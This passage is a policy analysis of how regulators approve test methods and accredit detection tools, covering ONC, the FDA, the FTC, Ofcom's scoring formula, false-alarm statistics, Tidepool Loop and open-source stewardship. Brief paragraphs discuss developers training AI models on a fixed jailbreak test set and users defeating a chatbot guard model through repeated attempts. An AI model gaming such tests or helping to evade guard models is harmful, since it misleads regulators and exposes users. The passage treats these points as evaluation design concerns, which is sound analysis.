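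ONC also approved a test suite from HIMSS, an association for health technology professionals, that checks whether a record system can send vaccination data to public immunisation registries. According to ONC's *New Testing Method Available for Standardized API Criterion*, HIMSS developed it as open-source software with the American Immunization Registry Association and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. That open collaboration makes it the closest of the approved alternatives to a community-built tool, although all three developers are established institutions and one is part of the government.

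In July 2022 ONC approved an alternative to Inferno from Drummond, a testing company, which gave software developers two ways to test the (g)(10) interface. The method runs on Touchstone, a platform owned by another company, AEGIS. Drummond (2022) described the approval as the result of more than a year of collaboration. Drummond is itself an authorised laboratory and certification body, so it already had staff, money and detailed knowledge of the programme. A volunteer project would probably find the approval process much harder.

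ONC fell far short of its five-year aim. In March 2026, most of the tools on its approved list were still government ones, and the HIMSS suite was the only entry under alternative methods. The list did not include the NCQA, NCPDP and Drummond tools. ONC may have withdrawn them, or the list may be incomplete, since it included no tool for electronic prescribing even though that requirement remained in force. A month later, ONC still said in its guidance for applicants that it aimed to make the transition "over the next five years", more than eight years after it had set the goal.

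Cost seems a likely reason for the slow progress. Outside developers have to recover what they spend on writing a tool, getting approval and keeping up with new standards, while Inferno is free. ONC's plans also point away from the 2017 aim, since the same list names Inferno as the future test tool for five newer requirements, most of them about how software sends insurers requests to approve treatment in advance.

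### What deregulation changed

ONC has also reduced the testing the programme requires. In 2017 it let developers declare that their products met 30 of the requirements, without a laboratory test. Healthcare Innovation's *ONC to Scale Back Oversight of EHRs* explains that the change applied to requirements about what a product can do, which laboratories had typically checked by watching a demonstration or reading documents. An outside group has little reason to write a test tool for a requirement that developers can meet by signing a statement.

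In 2025, ONC relaxed enforcement of some rules without repealing them. *Inferno Tech Talk* (2025), a set of slides from MITRE, the nonprofit research organisation that helps to build Inferno, reports that ONC would not act against products that could not record patients' sexual orientation or gender identity. That November, after the shutdown, ONC also gave developers until 1 March 2026 to make updates that had been due at the end of December. Because of such decisions, a test method can be fully traceable to the written requirement and still be stricter than what the regulator enforces.

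A larger change came in October 2026 with the HTI-5 final rule. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 requirements. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule removes 14, revises 7 and leaves 39 unchanged, and that most of the removals take effect between 28 December 2026 and 1 January 2027. ONC argued that many features had become so common that vendors would keep them without a requirement. It cited surveys showing that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified record system in 2024. Critics replied that hospitals and doctors would have to check those features themselves and negotiate to keep them.

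The effect on test tools is clearest in SITE, a collection of government tools for checking clinical documents and secure messages. In March 2026 ONC listed SITE's tools for ten requirements, of which HTI-5 removes seven and revises three. If an outside group had spent a year winning approval for a rival to SITE, much of its work would have lost its official purpose. Inferno is in a stronger position because ONC kept the (g)(10) requirement and, according to the *HTI-5 Final Rule*, wants to rebuild the programme around FHIR-based interfaces.

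HTI-5 also requires less evidence of how products perform outside the laboratory. According to National Law Review, developers no longer have to submit plans for testing their products in real clinical settings, and they report results only for certain interface requirements. Developers can also attest that they meet the requirement on designing software to reduce medical errors, instead of testing the finished design with users and reporting the results.

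The programme's earlier rules had also begun to regulate AI by requiring vendors of record software to support model cards for AI models that help clinicians make decisions. A model card is a short document on how a model was built and how well it works. HTI-5 removes the model card requirement, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Model cards disclose information about a model but do not test it, so the programme never had an approved method for deciding whether a clinical AI model was safe.

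### How the FDA and FTC approve methods

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different procedure for tools that help companies develop and evaluate medical devices. Under its Medical Device Development Tools programme, the FDA can qualify a questionnaire, laboratory model or biological test for a stated context of use, which specifies what the tool measures, in whom or what, and for what purpose. A device maker does not have to prove again that the tool is suitable unless it uses the tool outside that context.

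The first tool to qualify, in 2017, was the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, which asks people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily lives. The FDA could examine evidence that the questionnaire measured what it was meant to measure, even though it could not check patients' answers against a written standard for how breathless they should feel. For instance, scores should stay similar while a patient's condition is stable and change when the condition changes.

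The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves methods for confirming that a parent has agreed to the collection of a child's data. US law requires many online services to get this consent for children under 13, and the FTC's rules list acceptable ways to do so. Any interested party may propose another. The FTC publishes the proposal for public comment and must issue a written decision within 120 days. Once it approves a method, other companies can use it, including the applicant's competitors.

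In 2013 the FTC refused an application from AssertID, a company that proposed asking a parent's contacts on a social network to confirm who the parent was and that the child was theirs. AssertID had the burden of proof, and the FTC concluded that it had not provided enough evidence that the method would reliably identify parents. The idea had little research or practical experience behind it, and people can create fake profiles.

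### Where AI safety tests differ from interface tests

An AI regulator could adopt much of ONC's procedure unchanged, because worksheets, demonstrations, signed agreements and laboratory training do not depend on what a tool measures. Many open projects could also provide a record of public comment, since they already discuss proposed changes in public. A regulator might want comments from a wider group, because the people who comment on code are mostly programmers, while a propaganda filter also affects journalists and ordinary users who never visit the repository.

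Traceability is much harder to carry over. Inferno works because the standards state what a correct reply contains. For the same reason, Inferno and Touchstone ought to agree about the same product. When a developer thinks Inferno has failed a product unfairly, both sides can usually consult the standard. The standards can be ambiguous, and ONC's *Health IT Feedback and Inquiry Portal* keeps a public record of questions about the (g)(10) requirement and the test kit.

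Most AI safety properties have no such document. Suppose the volunteers with the propaganda classifier submit their labelled posts and scoring script as a test method. One of the posts is a news report that includes part of an extremist group's video. One reviewer may label it propaganda and another journalism, and a legal definition of terrorism content may not settle which label is right. Two careful teams could therefore build test sets on which the same filter scores 95% and 80%. If the regulator approved both sets, as ONC's policy on multiple methods would allow, companies would have a reason to choose the easier one.

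A reviewer also couldn't confirm that a jailbreak test is complete, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to jailbreak a chatbot. The (g)(10) requirement, by contrast, has a finite list of functions, so a reviewer can check that a test kit covers them all. A regulator could narrow a chatbot requirement to resisting a specified set of known jailbreaks, which a test method could cover fully. But passing would be weak evidence that a chatbot resists jailbreaks invented later, and a developer could train a model on the specified set, much as eClinicalWorks allegedly typed in the drug codes.

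Some AI safety tools perform tasks with a right answer, and ONC's approach would suit them well. A test can establish whether an AI agent stops within five seconds of a command, whether a log records every action the agent takes through other software, or whether a guard model returns its decisions in the agreed format. The fault in Inspect's limits on agents was of this kind. These properties matter because a safeguard must switch on to protect anyone, though they may seem minor beside the question of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

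The FDA's approach is better suited to properties without a right answer. The volunteers could ask for approval of their test set for one purpose, such as comparing how well filters detect English and Arabic propaganda of the types that circulated in 2025. They would have to show how often independent reviewers agreed on the labels, and whether the filters that scored best also caught the most propaganda on a working platform. The approval would not cover testing a chatbot's answers unless they supplied evidence for that use too. A plausible test set without such evidence would fail the standard that the FTC applied to AssertID, and many test sets might fail it, given the errors in well-funded benchmarks.

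An AI regulator would also need to ask for a test's error rate, which ONC's criteria leave out. A vendor whose correct reply fails an interface test has good reason to complain and can cite the standard. But a developer has no reason to complain when a safety test passes its dangerous model, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the model causes harm.

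## How a detection tool is scored for accreditation

Ofcom's scheme under the Online Safety Act will accredit protective tools themselves, whereas ONC approves methods for testing other people's products. Ofcom can then issue a Technology Notice ordering a social media or search service to use an accredited tool. The notice can cover only public posts for terrorism content, but it can also cover private messages for child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. For CSEA content, Ofcom can also order the service to do its best to develop or find suitable technology instead of using an accredited tool.

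The government approves the minimum standards of accuracy for these tools on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom consulted on the standards in December 2024 and published its advice on 8 May 2026. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September.

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), the draft that accompanied the advice, sets out the grades, pass marks and scoring formula. The Secretary of State had the final say and could have changed them, so the volunteers with the propaganda classifier would need to check each figure in the draft against the September text before applying.

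### What accreditation would mean

Under the draft, accreditation only allows Ofcom to consider ordering a service to use a tool. It does not mean that Ofcom or any other regulator has approved the tool or endorsed its use. It also does not guarantee that the tool complies with other laws, or that Ofcom will ever think it necessary to require the tool.

For Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), PUBLIC interviewed possible applicants, who said their willingness to take part would depend on commercial benefits such as greater credibility and an advantage in winning contracts. Those benefits exist only if buyers treat accreditation as a sign of quality, so applicants may want it to mean something close to the endorsement that Ofcom disclaims.

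Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) records that several respondents to the consultation, including Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and the social network X, also wanted accreditation to include a human rights impact assessment. The Open Rights Group warned that an attacker may be able to recreate an image from the digital fingerprint that a scanning tool stores. Ofcom replied that such risks depend on the service that uses the tool, which it will not know at accreditation, and that it will consider them before issuing a notice. However, it reserved the right to reject a tool if a court or the data protection regulator finds that the tool's developers broke UK data protection rules.

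Ofcom will accredit individual products, not techniques. Cyacomb, which makes detection software, argued that the Act would allow Ofcom to accredit hash matching as a whole. Hash matching compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with a database of fingerprints of known illegal material. Ofcom answered that the Act refers to a "kind of" technology elsewhere but not in this provision, and that a general approval would defeat the purpose of checking what each developer has done to make its tool accurate. That seems right, because two programs can use the same technique and differ greatly in how well they work. Under this approach, a company that copied and altered the volunteers' classifier would presumably need its own accreditation.

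### The evidence a developer submits

The draft uses an audit-based assessment built on questions to the developer. The questions fall under sixteen objectives, grouped into four principles.

| Principle | Weight | What the evidence has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 30% | Test results, including the false positive rate; quality of the data; consistent results in the intended settings; comparison with expert human judgement |
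| Fairness | 30% | Finding and reducing bias; careful data processing; whether Ofcom and user companies can understand the tool's decisions |
| Robustness | 30% | Secure development; steady performance over time; recovery from failures; reliable operation on different services and devices; resistance to attack |
| Maintainability | 10% | Managing risks and updates; quality assurance and monitoring; rules for keeping and deleting data; use of customer feedback |

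The questions are not part of the standards, so Ofcom can revise them without going back to the government. It published an illustrative set in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026). According to its consultation response, they cover, for example, how a developer checks code taken from others, whether sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and what would lead the developer to retrain its model as content changes.

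An answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if the evidence has notable limitations, and 0 points if the evidence is missing or appears misleading or inaccurate. A developer that submits misleading test results therefore scores no lower on that question than one that submits none.

Ofcom's draft standards apply the same principles to tools that detect terrorism content and tools that detect child sexual exploitation and abuse. One respondent objected that terrorism content is especially hard to detect because there are no standard definitions or shared databases of fingerprints, and because reviewers often need context to avoid deleting lawful posts. Ofcom agreed that the two kinds of content differ but said it had deliberately written standards general enough for both. As a result, the draft sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum rate of false alarms.

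### From grades to a pass or fail

An objective's score is the share of available points that the developer earned:

score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions).

The score for a principle uses the same formula but pools all the questions under that principle, so an objective with many questions counts for more than one with few. The overall score is then

0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M,

where T, F, R and M are the scores for technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

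To be accredited, a detection tool must score at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on each of the other objectives, 60 on each principle and 60 overall.

Suppose that the volunteers' classifier scores 85 for technical performance, 70 for fairness, 65 for robustness and 35 for maintainability. Its overall score is

(0.3 × 85) + (0.3 × 70) + (0.3 × 65) + (0.1 × 35) = 69.5.

The classifier's weighted total is well above 60, but it fails because its maintainability score is below 60. Although maintainability carries only 10% of the weight, a low score there fails a tool just as a low score for technical performance does.

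Any tool that scores at least 60 for each principle must also have a weighted average of at least 60, whatever the weights, so the overall floor never affects who passes. If the final standards keep this design, the formula will only give applicants an overall score to quote.

The floors for the principles and objectives matter more, and they allow a good deal of weak evidence. If a developer earns 5 points on a share p of the questions and 1 point on the rest, its score is

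20 + 80p.

A tool can score 60 with full marks on only half the questions and notable limitations in its evidence on the other half. The performance metrics objective is stricter because a score of 80 requires full marks on three-quarters of the questions. That score measures the quality of the evidence, not the percentage of illegal content the tool catches.

### Whether the scoring favours organisations

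The invented score of 35 for maintainability is plausible for a volunteer project. In a hypothetical assessment, Ofcom asks eight questions under this principle, each worth up to 5 points. The volunteers earn full marks on two because their public repository records every code change and bug report. They earn 1 point on each of four others because they monitor the classifier's performance and check new releases but have never written down a procedure. They earn nothing on the last two, about organisational risk and how long they keep data, because they have no evidence. That makes 14 points out of 40, or 35%.

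The scheme favours organisations to some extent, because a small company with a worse classifier might score better if it already has a quality assurance policy and a data retention schedule for other reasons. But the volunteers' problem is partly paperwork. Full evidence on the two questions they could not answer would raise their total to 24 points and their score to exactly 60. Someone with compliance experience could probably help them write and follow suitable procedures in a few weeks.

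The requirement also makes sense because a service under a Technology Notice has to use the tool, and a propaganda classifier that nobody updates will get worse as propagandists change their methods. In the consultation, the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime in the UK, raised a related concern that services might update their own systems faster than a developer could adapt an accredited tool to them.

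The draft marks three objectives (comparison with human judgement, bias and data processing) on which some developers may struggle to provide evidence because they lack access to the training data or to the tool's inputs and outputs. If a developer has a valid reason for having no evidence, the assessor leaves the question out of the calculation instead of scoring it zero. This could help a volunteer project on CSEA, because few people can lawfully hold the material. But the draft makes no such allowance under maintainability, where volunteers are likely to need it most.

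Ofcom says in its consultation response that the eligibility of open-source tools will depend on a "clearly identified owner or responsible party for development and ongoing maintenance". This adds a condition to the Act's test, which is based on accuracy alone. A dozen volunteers with no steward apparently could not apply, however accurate their classifier was. A foundation could meet the condition by taking responsibility for the classifier without owning the code, since Ofcom would accept an owner "or responsible party".

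The same response is less helpful on security. A respondent had asked how assessors would apply the secure development objective to a tool whose developers had deliberately published its code. Ofcom's reply covered eligibility and pointed to its illustrative questions on interpretability, but did not explain whether an assessor would count public code as a weakness, a strength or neither. Propagandists could study the volunteers' classifier to find posts it misses, but outside researchers could also find and report those gaps, which they could not easily do with a company's private tool.

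### Why Ofcom chose an audit

Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed two versions of the scheme. Tools would either be assessed by audit alone, or those that passed the audit would then undergo independent performance testing by Ofcom or a third party. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom chose the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns.

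PUBLIC's feasibility study explains what those concerns involve. Its researchers worked from April to August 2025 under a contract listed at £124,825 on the government's procurement website (Contracts Finder, 2025). They interviewed 24 people or organisations from government, other regulators, technology companies, civil society and existing accreditation schemes. They also collected seven survey responses on costs and reviewed comparable schemes and past government contracts. The study gives PUBLIC's views, which are not necessarily Ofcom's.

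| Estimated cost of the scheme | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each year afterwards | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Independent testing would multiply both the low and high estimates of the set-up cost by about five and roughly double the running cost. The ranges are wide because they cover very different ways of delivering the scheme, and they rest on only seven survey responses. PUBLIC expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up and each accreditation to take 4 to 9 months. It projected 40 to 80 applicants per accreditation period and found that the number of applicants would barely affect any cost except staffing.

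Much of the extra money would go on data and a secure place to use it. A tester needs illegal content to see what a tool catches and benign content to see what it wrongly flags. Few organisations can lawfully handle CSEA material, so Ofcom would need formal agreements with those that do, along with strict access controls. The people PUBLIC interviewed preferred to keep the material on the tester's own premises, although the law does not forbid cloud storage. Ofcom had also looked at ways to reduce the risk that developers had already used the test data to build their tools, a problem that helped make SWE-bench Verified unreliable.

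These legal difficulties are much smaller for terrorism content, which PUBLIC says Ofcom could host more flexibly. PUBLIC's cost estimates cover the whole scheme, so they don't show how much cheaper it would be to test only tools that detect terrorism content, such as the volunteers' classifier. Ofcom could have required testing for these tools and used the audit alone for CSEA tools, but two sets of rules would have made the scheme more complicated and placed an extra requirement on developers of terrorism-detection tools.

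Several respondents wanted common test data. The NCA suggested that running every tool on the same datasets, including real abuse images, could build trust in the assessment, though it asked who would supply and store the data. Videntifier, which makes hash-matching technology, proposed that developers report results against named industry databases or a standard test database. Ofcom decided not to prescribe test data in the audit. It argued that there would be no straightforward way to know whether a developer had processed the data or the results to make the tool look more accurate than it was.

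Ofcom's argument that developers could cheat on a prescribed dataset is sound, but it applies equally to the audit Ofcom chose. An assessor who cannot detect cheating on a prescribed dataset will find it even harder to detect when the developer also picks the data. A common dataset would at least make the claimed results comparable. The risk of dishonesty is a reason for someone other than the developer to run the tests.

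Outsiders can check an open tool's code for hidden processing and rerun its tests. With a private tool, the assessor has to rely mostly on documents the vendor wrote. The scoring does not clearly reward open tools for this advantage.

Independent testing would also have limits. One respondent pointed out that a tool built to detect sexual extortion might label a message soliciting abuse images as benign, and so could score worse for missing content it was not designed to find. X wanted tools to be evaluated continuously on its own platform rather than on a hypothetical service. Ofcom replied that it cannot involve a particular service before it knows where it might require the tool, but that it will consider independent compatibility testing when it decides whether to issue a notice. Some tools may therefore still be tested independently later in the process, on the narrower question of compatibility.

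### When illegal content is rare

Neither the overall score nor the performance grade tells a service what proportion of a tool's flags will be correct. That depends on how common the illegal content is, as well as on the tool. Suppose that users of the video site upload 10 million items in a month, of which 100 are terrorist propaganda. The classifier catches 90% of the propaganda and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, its false positive rate. The numbers of correct and incorrect flags are then

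correct: 100 × 0.9 = 90

incorrect: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000.

The share of flags that are correct is

90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99% of flags are wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of uploads. A moderator who spent one minute on each flag would need about 168 hours to check them all and would find 90 items of propaganda, which the site might consider worthwhile. Automatic removal would be much harder to defend, because it would take down 10,000 lawful posts to stop 90 illegal ones. Journalists and researchers who quote extremist material would probably lose posts more often than people who upload cookery videos.

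Even if the classifier caught all 100 items, the share of correct flags would rise only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could make no more than about one false alarm per 111,000 lawful posts.

Ofcom knows that most of what these tools scan is benign, and the performance objective mentions the false positive rate. Under that objective, assessors also consider whether the results show that a tool is suitable for the settings its developer intended. An assessor could therefore challenge a false positive rate of 0.1% in a tool meant for very large platforms. But the draft's formula does not require this, and a tool could receive full marks for a thorough, honest report of a 0.1% rate.

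There is a reasonable case against a fixed limit on the false positive rate, because the acceptable rate depends on the size of the service and on whether a person reviews each flag. At a rate of 0.1%, a forum with 20,000 posts a month would see about 20 false alarms, which one moderator could check in a morning. Ofcom will know the service's size and review process only when it considers a notice. It will still need a reliable false positive rate then, but the audit gives it the developer's own figure.

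### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Showing that a false positive rate is very low takes a surprisingly large number of tests. Suppose that the volunteers want to claim that their classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 lawful posts. They run it on n independent posts and see no false alarms. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the probability of such a clean run would be

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

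For 95% confidence, that probability can be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

They therefore need about 30,000 posts without a false alarm, which is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 47,400 posts in total to support the same claim.

Even a very good tool can fail to achieve a clean run. If the classifier's true error rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the claim, it would still have about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 posts. To show that at least half its flags would be correct on the video site, the volunteers would need a clean run of about 333,000 posts.

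The test posts must be independent. Thirty thousand slightly different copies of the same football clip would provide little more evidence than one post, because the classifier would probably treat them all alike. The posts must also resemble what users upload, since results on news articles would show very little about how the classifier handles memes.

Given these numbers, Ofcom could use a cheaper form of independent testing than the kind it rejected. A tester can measure false alarms with benign posts alone, which are plentiful and mostly lawful to hold. Measuring detection takes far less data, since 1,000 varied propaganda posts would be enough to estimate a 90% detection rate to within about two percentage points. Ofcom could run its own false-alarm test on every tool and rely on the audit for detection where the law makes it hard to test with illegal material. It would have to consider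 both results together, because a tool that never flags anything would pass the false-alarm test.

### Certificates that state a failure probability

*Bounding the Black Box*, the 2026 proposal for certifying neural networks, would make a limit on the error rate part of the approval. The certificate for the volunteers' tool might cover release 2.3 at its default sensitivity, with a limit of 1 false alarm per 10,000 lawful posts in English and Arabic.

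The video site could use that figure, but not a score of 69.5, in the calculation above to work out how many moderators it needed. Outsiders could also challenge the certificate. If a researcher ran the classifier on 10,000 comparable posts and found five false alarms, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a tool within the limit would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time. A similar experiment could show that an assessor had been generous in grading evidence, but not that the grade was wrong.

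Regulators in other fields already set numerical limits. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, due to take effect on 25 January 2027, requires online platforms to use age checks that meet minimum levels of accuracy. Every method a platform offers must meet a basic minimum, and at least one method must meet a stricter minimum. According to Biometric Update's *New York age assurance certifications signal shift from rules to results*, the Age Check Certification Scheme has named the first eight vendors to qualify. Age is easy to test because a tester can compare the software's estimate with a person's date of birth. Terrorism content has no equivalent record, so a classifier's measured failure rate would depend partly on who labelled the posts.

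A classifier could also meet an average limit of 1 error in 10,000 lawful posts while treating languages unequally, making almost no mistakes in English but wrongly flagging Arabic posts much more often. The volunteers would have to test the two languages separately, with about 30,000 lawful posts in each. Ofcom's fairness principle at least requires developers to look for this kind of problem, and Ofcom's questions about maintenance and security cover areas where nobody has a meaningful failure rate. An authority could keep those parts of the audit and replace the performance grade with limits on measured error rates.

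The statistics become less useful when someone is trying to defeat the tool. The 30,000 test posts stand in for what ordinary users upload, but a propagandist chooses posts because the classifier is likely to miss them. The problem is worse for a guard model on a chatbot, where a user can immediately see that an attempt has failed and try another wording. If the guard catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

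1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A user learns from each refusal, so real attempts are not independent and the true figure could be higher. A useful certificate for a guard model would have to state how often a determined user succeeds within a given number of attempts, rather than how often a single message gets past the model.

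## Who is answerable for a tool with no single owner

A certificate that states a maximum error rate is of limited use unless someone has to act when the tool exceeds it. Open-source licences usually leave nobody with that duty. Under the MIT licence, one of the most common, users receive software "as is" and its authors accept no liability for damage. In *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, Neag, who advises on EU policy at the Open Source Security Foundation, calls this model of "no warranties, no liabilities" a foundational principle that has allowed open source to grow.

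The disclaimers protect the dozen volunteers behind the propaganda classifier, but others can still accept responsibility for it. The Apache licence, another common one, expressly lets people who redistribute software offer a warranty on their own behalf. An organisation could therefore adopt the classifier and become its legal manufacturer. A foundation or laboratory could sign a statement about it, or the companies that use it could answer for faults in their own products.

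### How Tidepool Loop got a manufacturer

The best example of adoption comes from diabetes care. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose, called severe hypoglycaemia. Loop is an open-source iPhone app that reads a glucose sensor, predicts future glucose levels and adjusts an insulin pump every five minutes. Nate Racklyeft founded the project, volunteers developed it, and users built the app themselves from the published code.

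Tidepool (2018), a Californian non-profit that writes diabetes software, estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 people used this do-it-yourself (DIY) version. Most needed an old, second-hand pump to make it work, and many doctors would not recommend software that the FDA had not cleared. Tidepool reported that the FDA would welcome an organisation that took responsibility for supporting the software and tracking its safety. It offered to be that organisation, and hired the project's lead developer and Katie DiSimone, who ran its online documentation. Two charities gave $6 million, according to JDRF's *Tidepool to Develop an FDA-Regulated Insulin Delivery App*.

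Tidepool started from the volunteers' code but planned to restrict what users could do with it. DiSimone (2019), in *Tidepool Loop v1.0*, listed the intended changes for the FDA. The app would set minimum and maximum values for settings such as the target glucose range and the largest single dose. It would drop a model of insulin action that let users assume a dose wore off in two hours, which DiSimone considered unrealistic. It would also ignore meals recorded in other apps, because a stray entry could trigger an insulin dose.

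Other changes made it easier for one organisation to answer for the product. Tidepool would drop connections to outside services that it did not intend to test, and add a way to report adverse events from within the app. DIY users could choose from nine common modifications to the code. Tidepool's users could not modify their code, but Tidepool planned to build in the preferences behind two of the nine.

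### The evidence for clearance

Tidepool applied in December 2020 for 510(k) clearance, which requires an applicant to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared its app with Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care. *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey*, a case study from the Digital Medicine Society, explains that the FDA had created separate routes for sensors, pumps and the software that controls them. Tidepool could therefore submit the software without owning any hardware.

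The main clinical evidence came from people who were already using the DIY version or about to start. According to Tidepool's summary for the FDA, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the Jaeb Center for Health Research followed 872 of them in daily life. Only 175 were the kind of user Tidepool intended to serve, because the others were too young, took a different insulin or had often chosen settings that the new app would not allow. Those 175 people spent 62% of the time in the recommended glucose range at the start and 70% over the following months.

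The number of severe hypoglycaemic events also fell. The table gives rates per 100 person-years, and the third "before" rate was calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Events in 3 months before | Rate before | Events in first 6 months | Rate during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 175 | 84 | 192.0 | 23 | 42.3 |
| 149 with no earlier event | 0 | 0 | 10 | 21.7 |
| 26 with an earlier event | 84 | about 1,290 | 13 | 154.7 |

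The fall is large, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten people accounted for 64 of the 84 earlier events, so the starting rate depended heavily on a few people's very bad three months. Such people tend to do better afterwards with or without new software, and the study had no control group to show how much they would have improved anyway. Two randomised trials supported Control-IQ. The 175 people were also unusually well off, since 68% lived in households with incomes of at least $100,000.

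Tidepool also gave the FDA evidence from a usability study, in which 51 people carried out critical tasks in simulated conditions, and from more than 2,900 automated tests that ran on every build of the software. It also listed every software component in the app, including the open-source ones, and noted whether each still had active support.

The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023, 767 days after the application. It had also reviewed Tidepool's procedures for adding new pumps and sensors, so changes that followed those procedures would not need another application. The clearance letter names Tidepool's chief executive, Howard Look, and gives the organisation's address. It lists duties that no volunteer on the DIY project had, such as reporting adverse events, labelling the product truthfully and keeping a record of every approved change. FDA rules also required a plan for how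 Tidepool and the makers of the connected devices would divide complaints and investigations between them.

Tidepool publishes its FDA submissions and meeting minutes, which another open project could use as a guide.

### What happened to the two versions

DIY Loop continued as a separate project. Tidepool had always said it would support only its own version, although its staff could keep contributing to DIY Loop. The clearance for Tidepool's version does not cover DIY Loop, even though the two run the same basic algorithm. If DIY Loop gives someone too much insulin, they can report a bug, but no manufacturer has to investigate.

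Tidepool's version reached patients long after the FDA cleared it, because no compatible pump was available at the time of clearance. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that in 2023 Medtronic and Tidepool abandoned plans for a compatible pump, and another partner, Insulet, was putting all its resources into its own products.

DEKA Research and Development, an engineering company, then rewrote Tidepool Loop in another programming language and built it into a pump. The FDA cleared this version in March 2024, and the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how DEKA showed that it had copied the software faithfully. DEKA ran both versions through about one million randomly generated 24-hour scenarios, and the results were equivalent in 99.76% of them. DEKA traced the differences in the other 2,400 or so to tiny rounding errors that occasionally pushed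 a number across a threshold, and concluded that its software had behaved as intended.

Sequel Med Tech launched the pump as twiist in July 2025, two and a half years after Tidepool's clearance (Diabettech, *A “twiist” of Fate*, 2026). Diabettech, a blog, estimates that twiist had 2,000 to 5,000 users by the end of 2025, but calls its figures speculative. In May 2026 Tidepool described its software as a licensed product that other companies distribute. Sequel is also preparing to offer a competing algorithm on the same pump, and Diabeloop (2026) expects that algorithm to launch in the United States in 2027.

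Legal responsibility moved with the product. The FDA (2026) addressed a June letter clearing the twiist system to DEKA. The agency had planned to order Tidepool to study the software's safety after launch, because it was uncertain how well the original results applied to a broader population. That study had not begun when the FDA cleared DEKA's version, because Tidepool's app was not yet on the market. DEKA had relied on the same results, which left the same uncertainty, so the FDA said it would order a study from DEKA as well. A twiist user with a complaint therefore has an identifiable company to approach, although volunteers wrote the first version of the algorithm.

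### An adopter for the classifier

A charity could do for the propaganda classifier what Tidepool did for Loop. It might choose release 2.3, hire two of the volunteers and publish the result under its own name. Following Tidepool's example, it would set a minimum sensitivity so that the forum could not go below the level the charity had tested. It would also drop any language it lacked good test data for, and give users a way to report missed propaganda and wrongly flagged posts.

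The charity could collect evidence from the companies that already use the classifier, much as Tidepool learned from DIY users. It would probably have to discard much of that evidence, because only a fifth of the people in the Loop study matched the intended users, and logs from a forum with its own settings might be just as unhelpful. But the charity would give Ofcom the responsible party it wants, and its staff could write the procedures for which the volunteers received poor maintainability scores.

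The main drawback is that the two versions would diverge, because the volunteers would keep publishing monthly releases while the charity tested an older one. Tidepool could tolerate a slow process because the body's response to insulin does not change from year to year. Propaganda changes, so an adopted classifier two years behind might miss much of what the volunteers' latest release would catch.

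DEKA's comparison method would help with only some updates. If the charity rewrote the classifier or moved it to different chips, it could run the old and new versions on a million posts and examine every disagreement. Rounding might move posts that score close to the threshold across it, as happened with some of DEKA's scenarios. But a retrained classifier is meant to give different answers from the old one, so a comparison could not show that the old evidence still applied.

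Finding a willing adopter may be harder than setting one up. Loop had users whose health depended on it and charities dedicated to their disease. For a content filter, it is less clear who besides the companies using it would spend millions of dollars to give it a legal manufacturer.

### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has tried to create a role with fewer duties than a manufacturer's. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market, and puts most of the duties on the companies that sell them. Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) reproduces the relevant article and the introductory recitals, which explain the Act's purpose. According to the recitals, the Act does not apply to people who contribute code to an open-source project they are not responsible for, and free software that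 its makers do not monetise is generally outside the rules for manufacturers.

Open-source software stewards fall in between. The Act limits the role to organisations that play a main part in keeping a project viable, and to software intended for commercial use. A steward may host the code, govern the project or steer its development. Foundations can qualify, as can companies that publish open-source software in the course of their business.

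Stewards' main duties under Article 24 are to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy, to cooperate with the authorities that police the market and, to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The Act exempts stewards from administrative fines, but they cannot put the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules, on the software they support.

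The classifier has no steward, although the chatbot company might become one if it began to host and steer the project. Many other projects have no steward either. Neag notes that a modern program can depend on hundreds or thousands of open-source components, and that individuals or informal groups outside any foundation maintain many of them. Neag does not count how many widely used packages have a steward, but rules that apply only to stewards would not cover the components that these individuals and informal groups maintain.

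### What Article 25 allows

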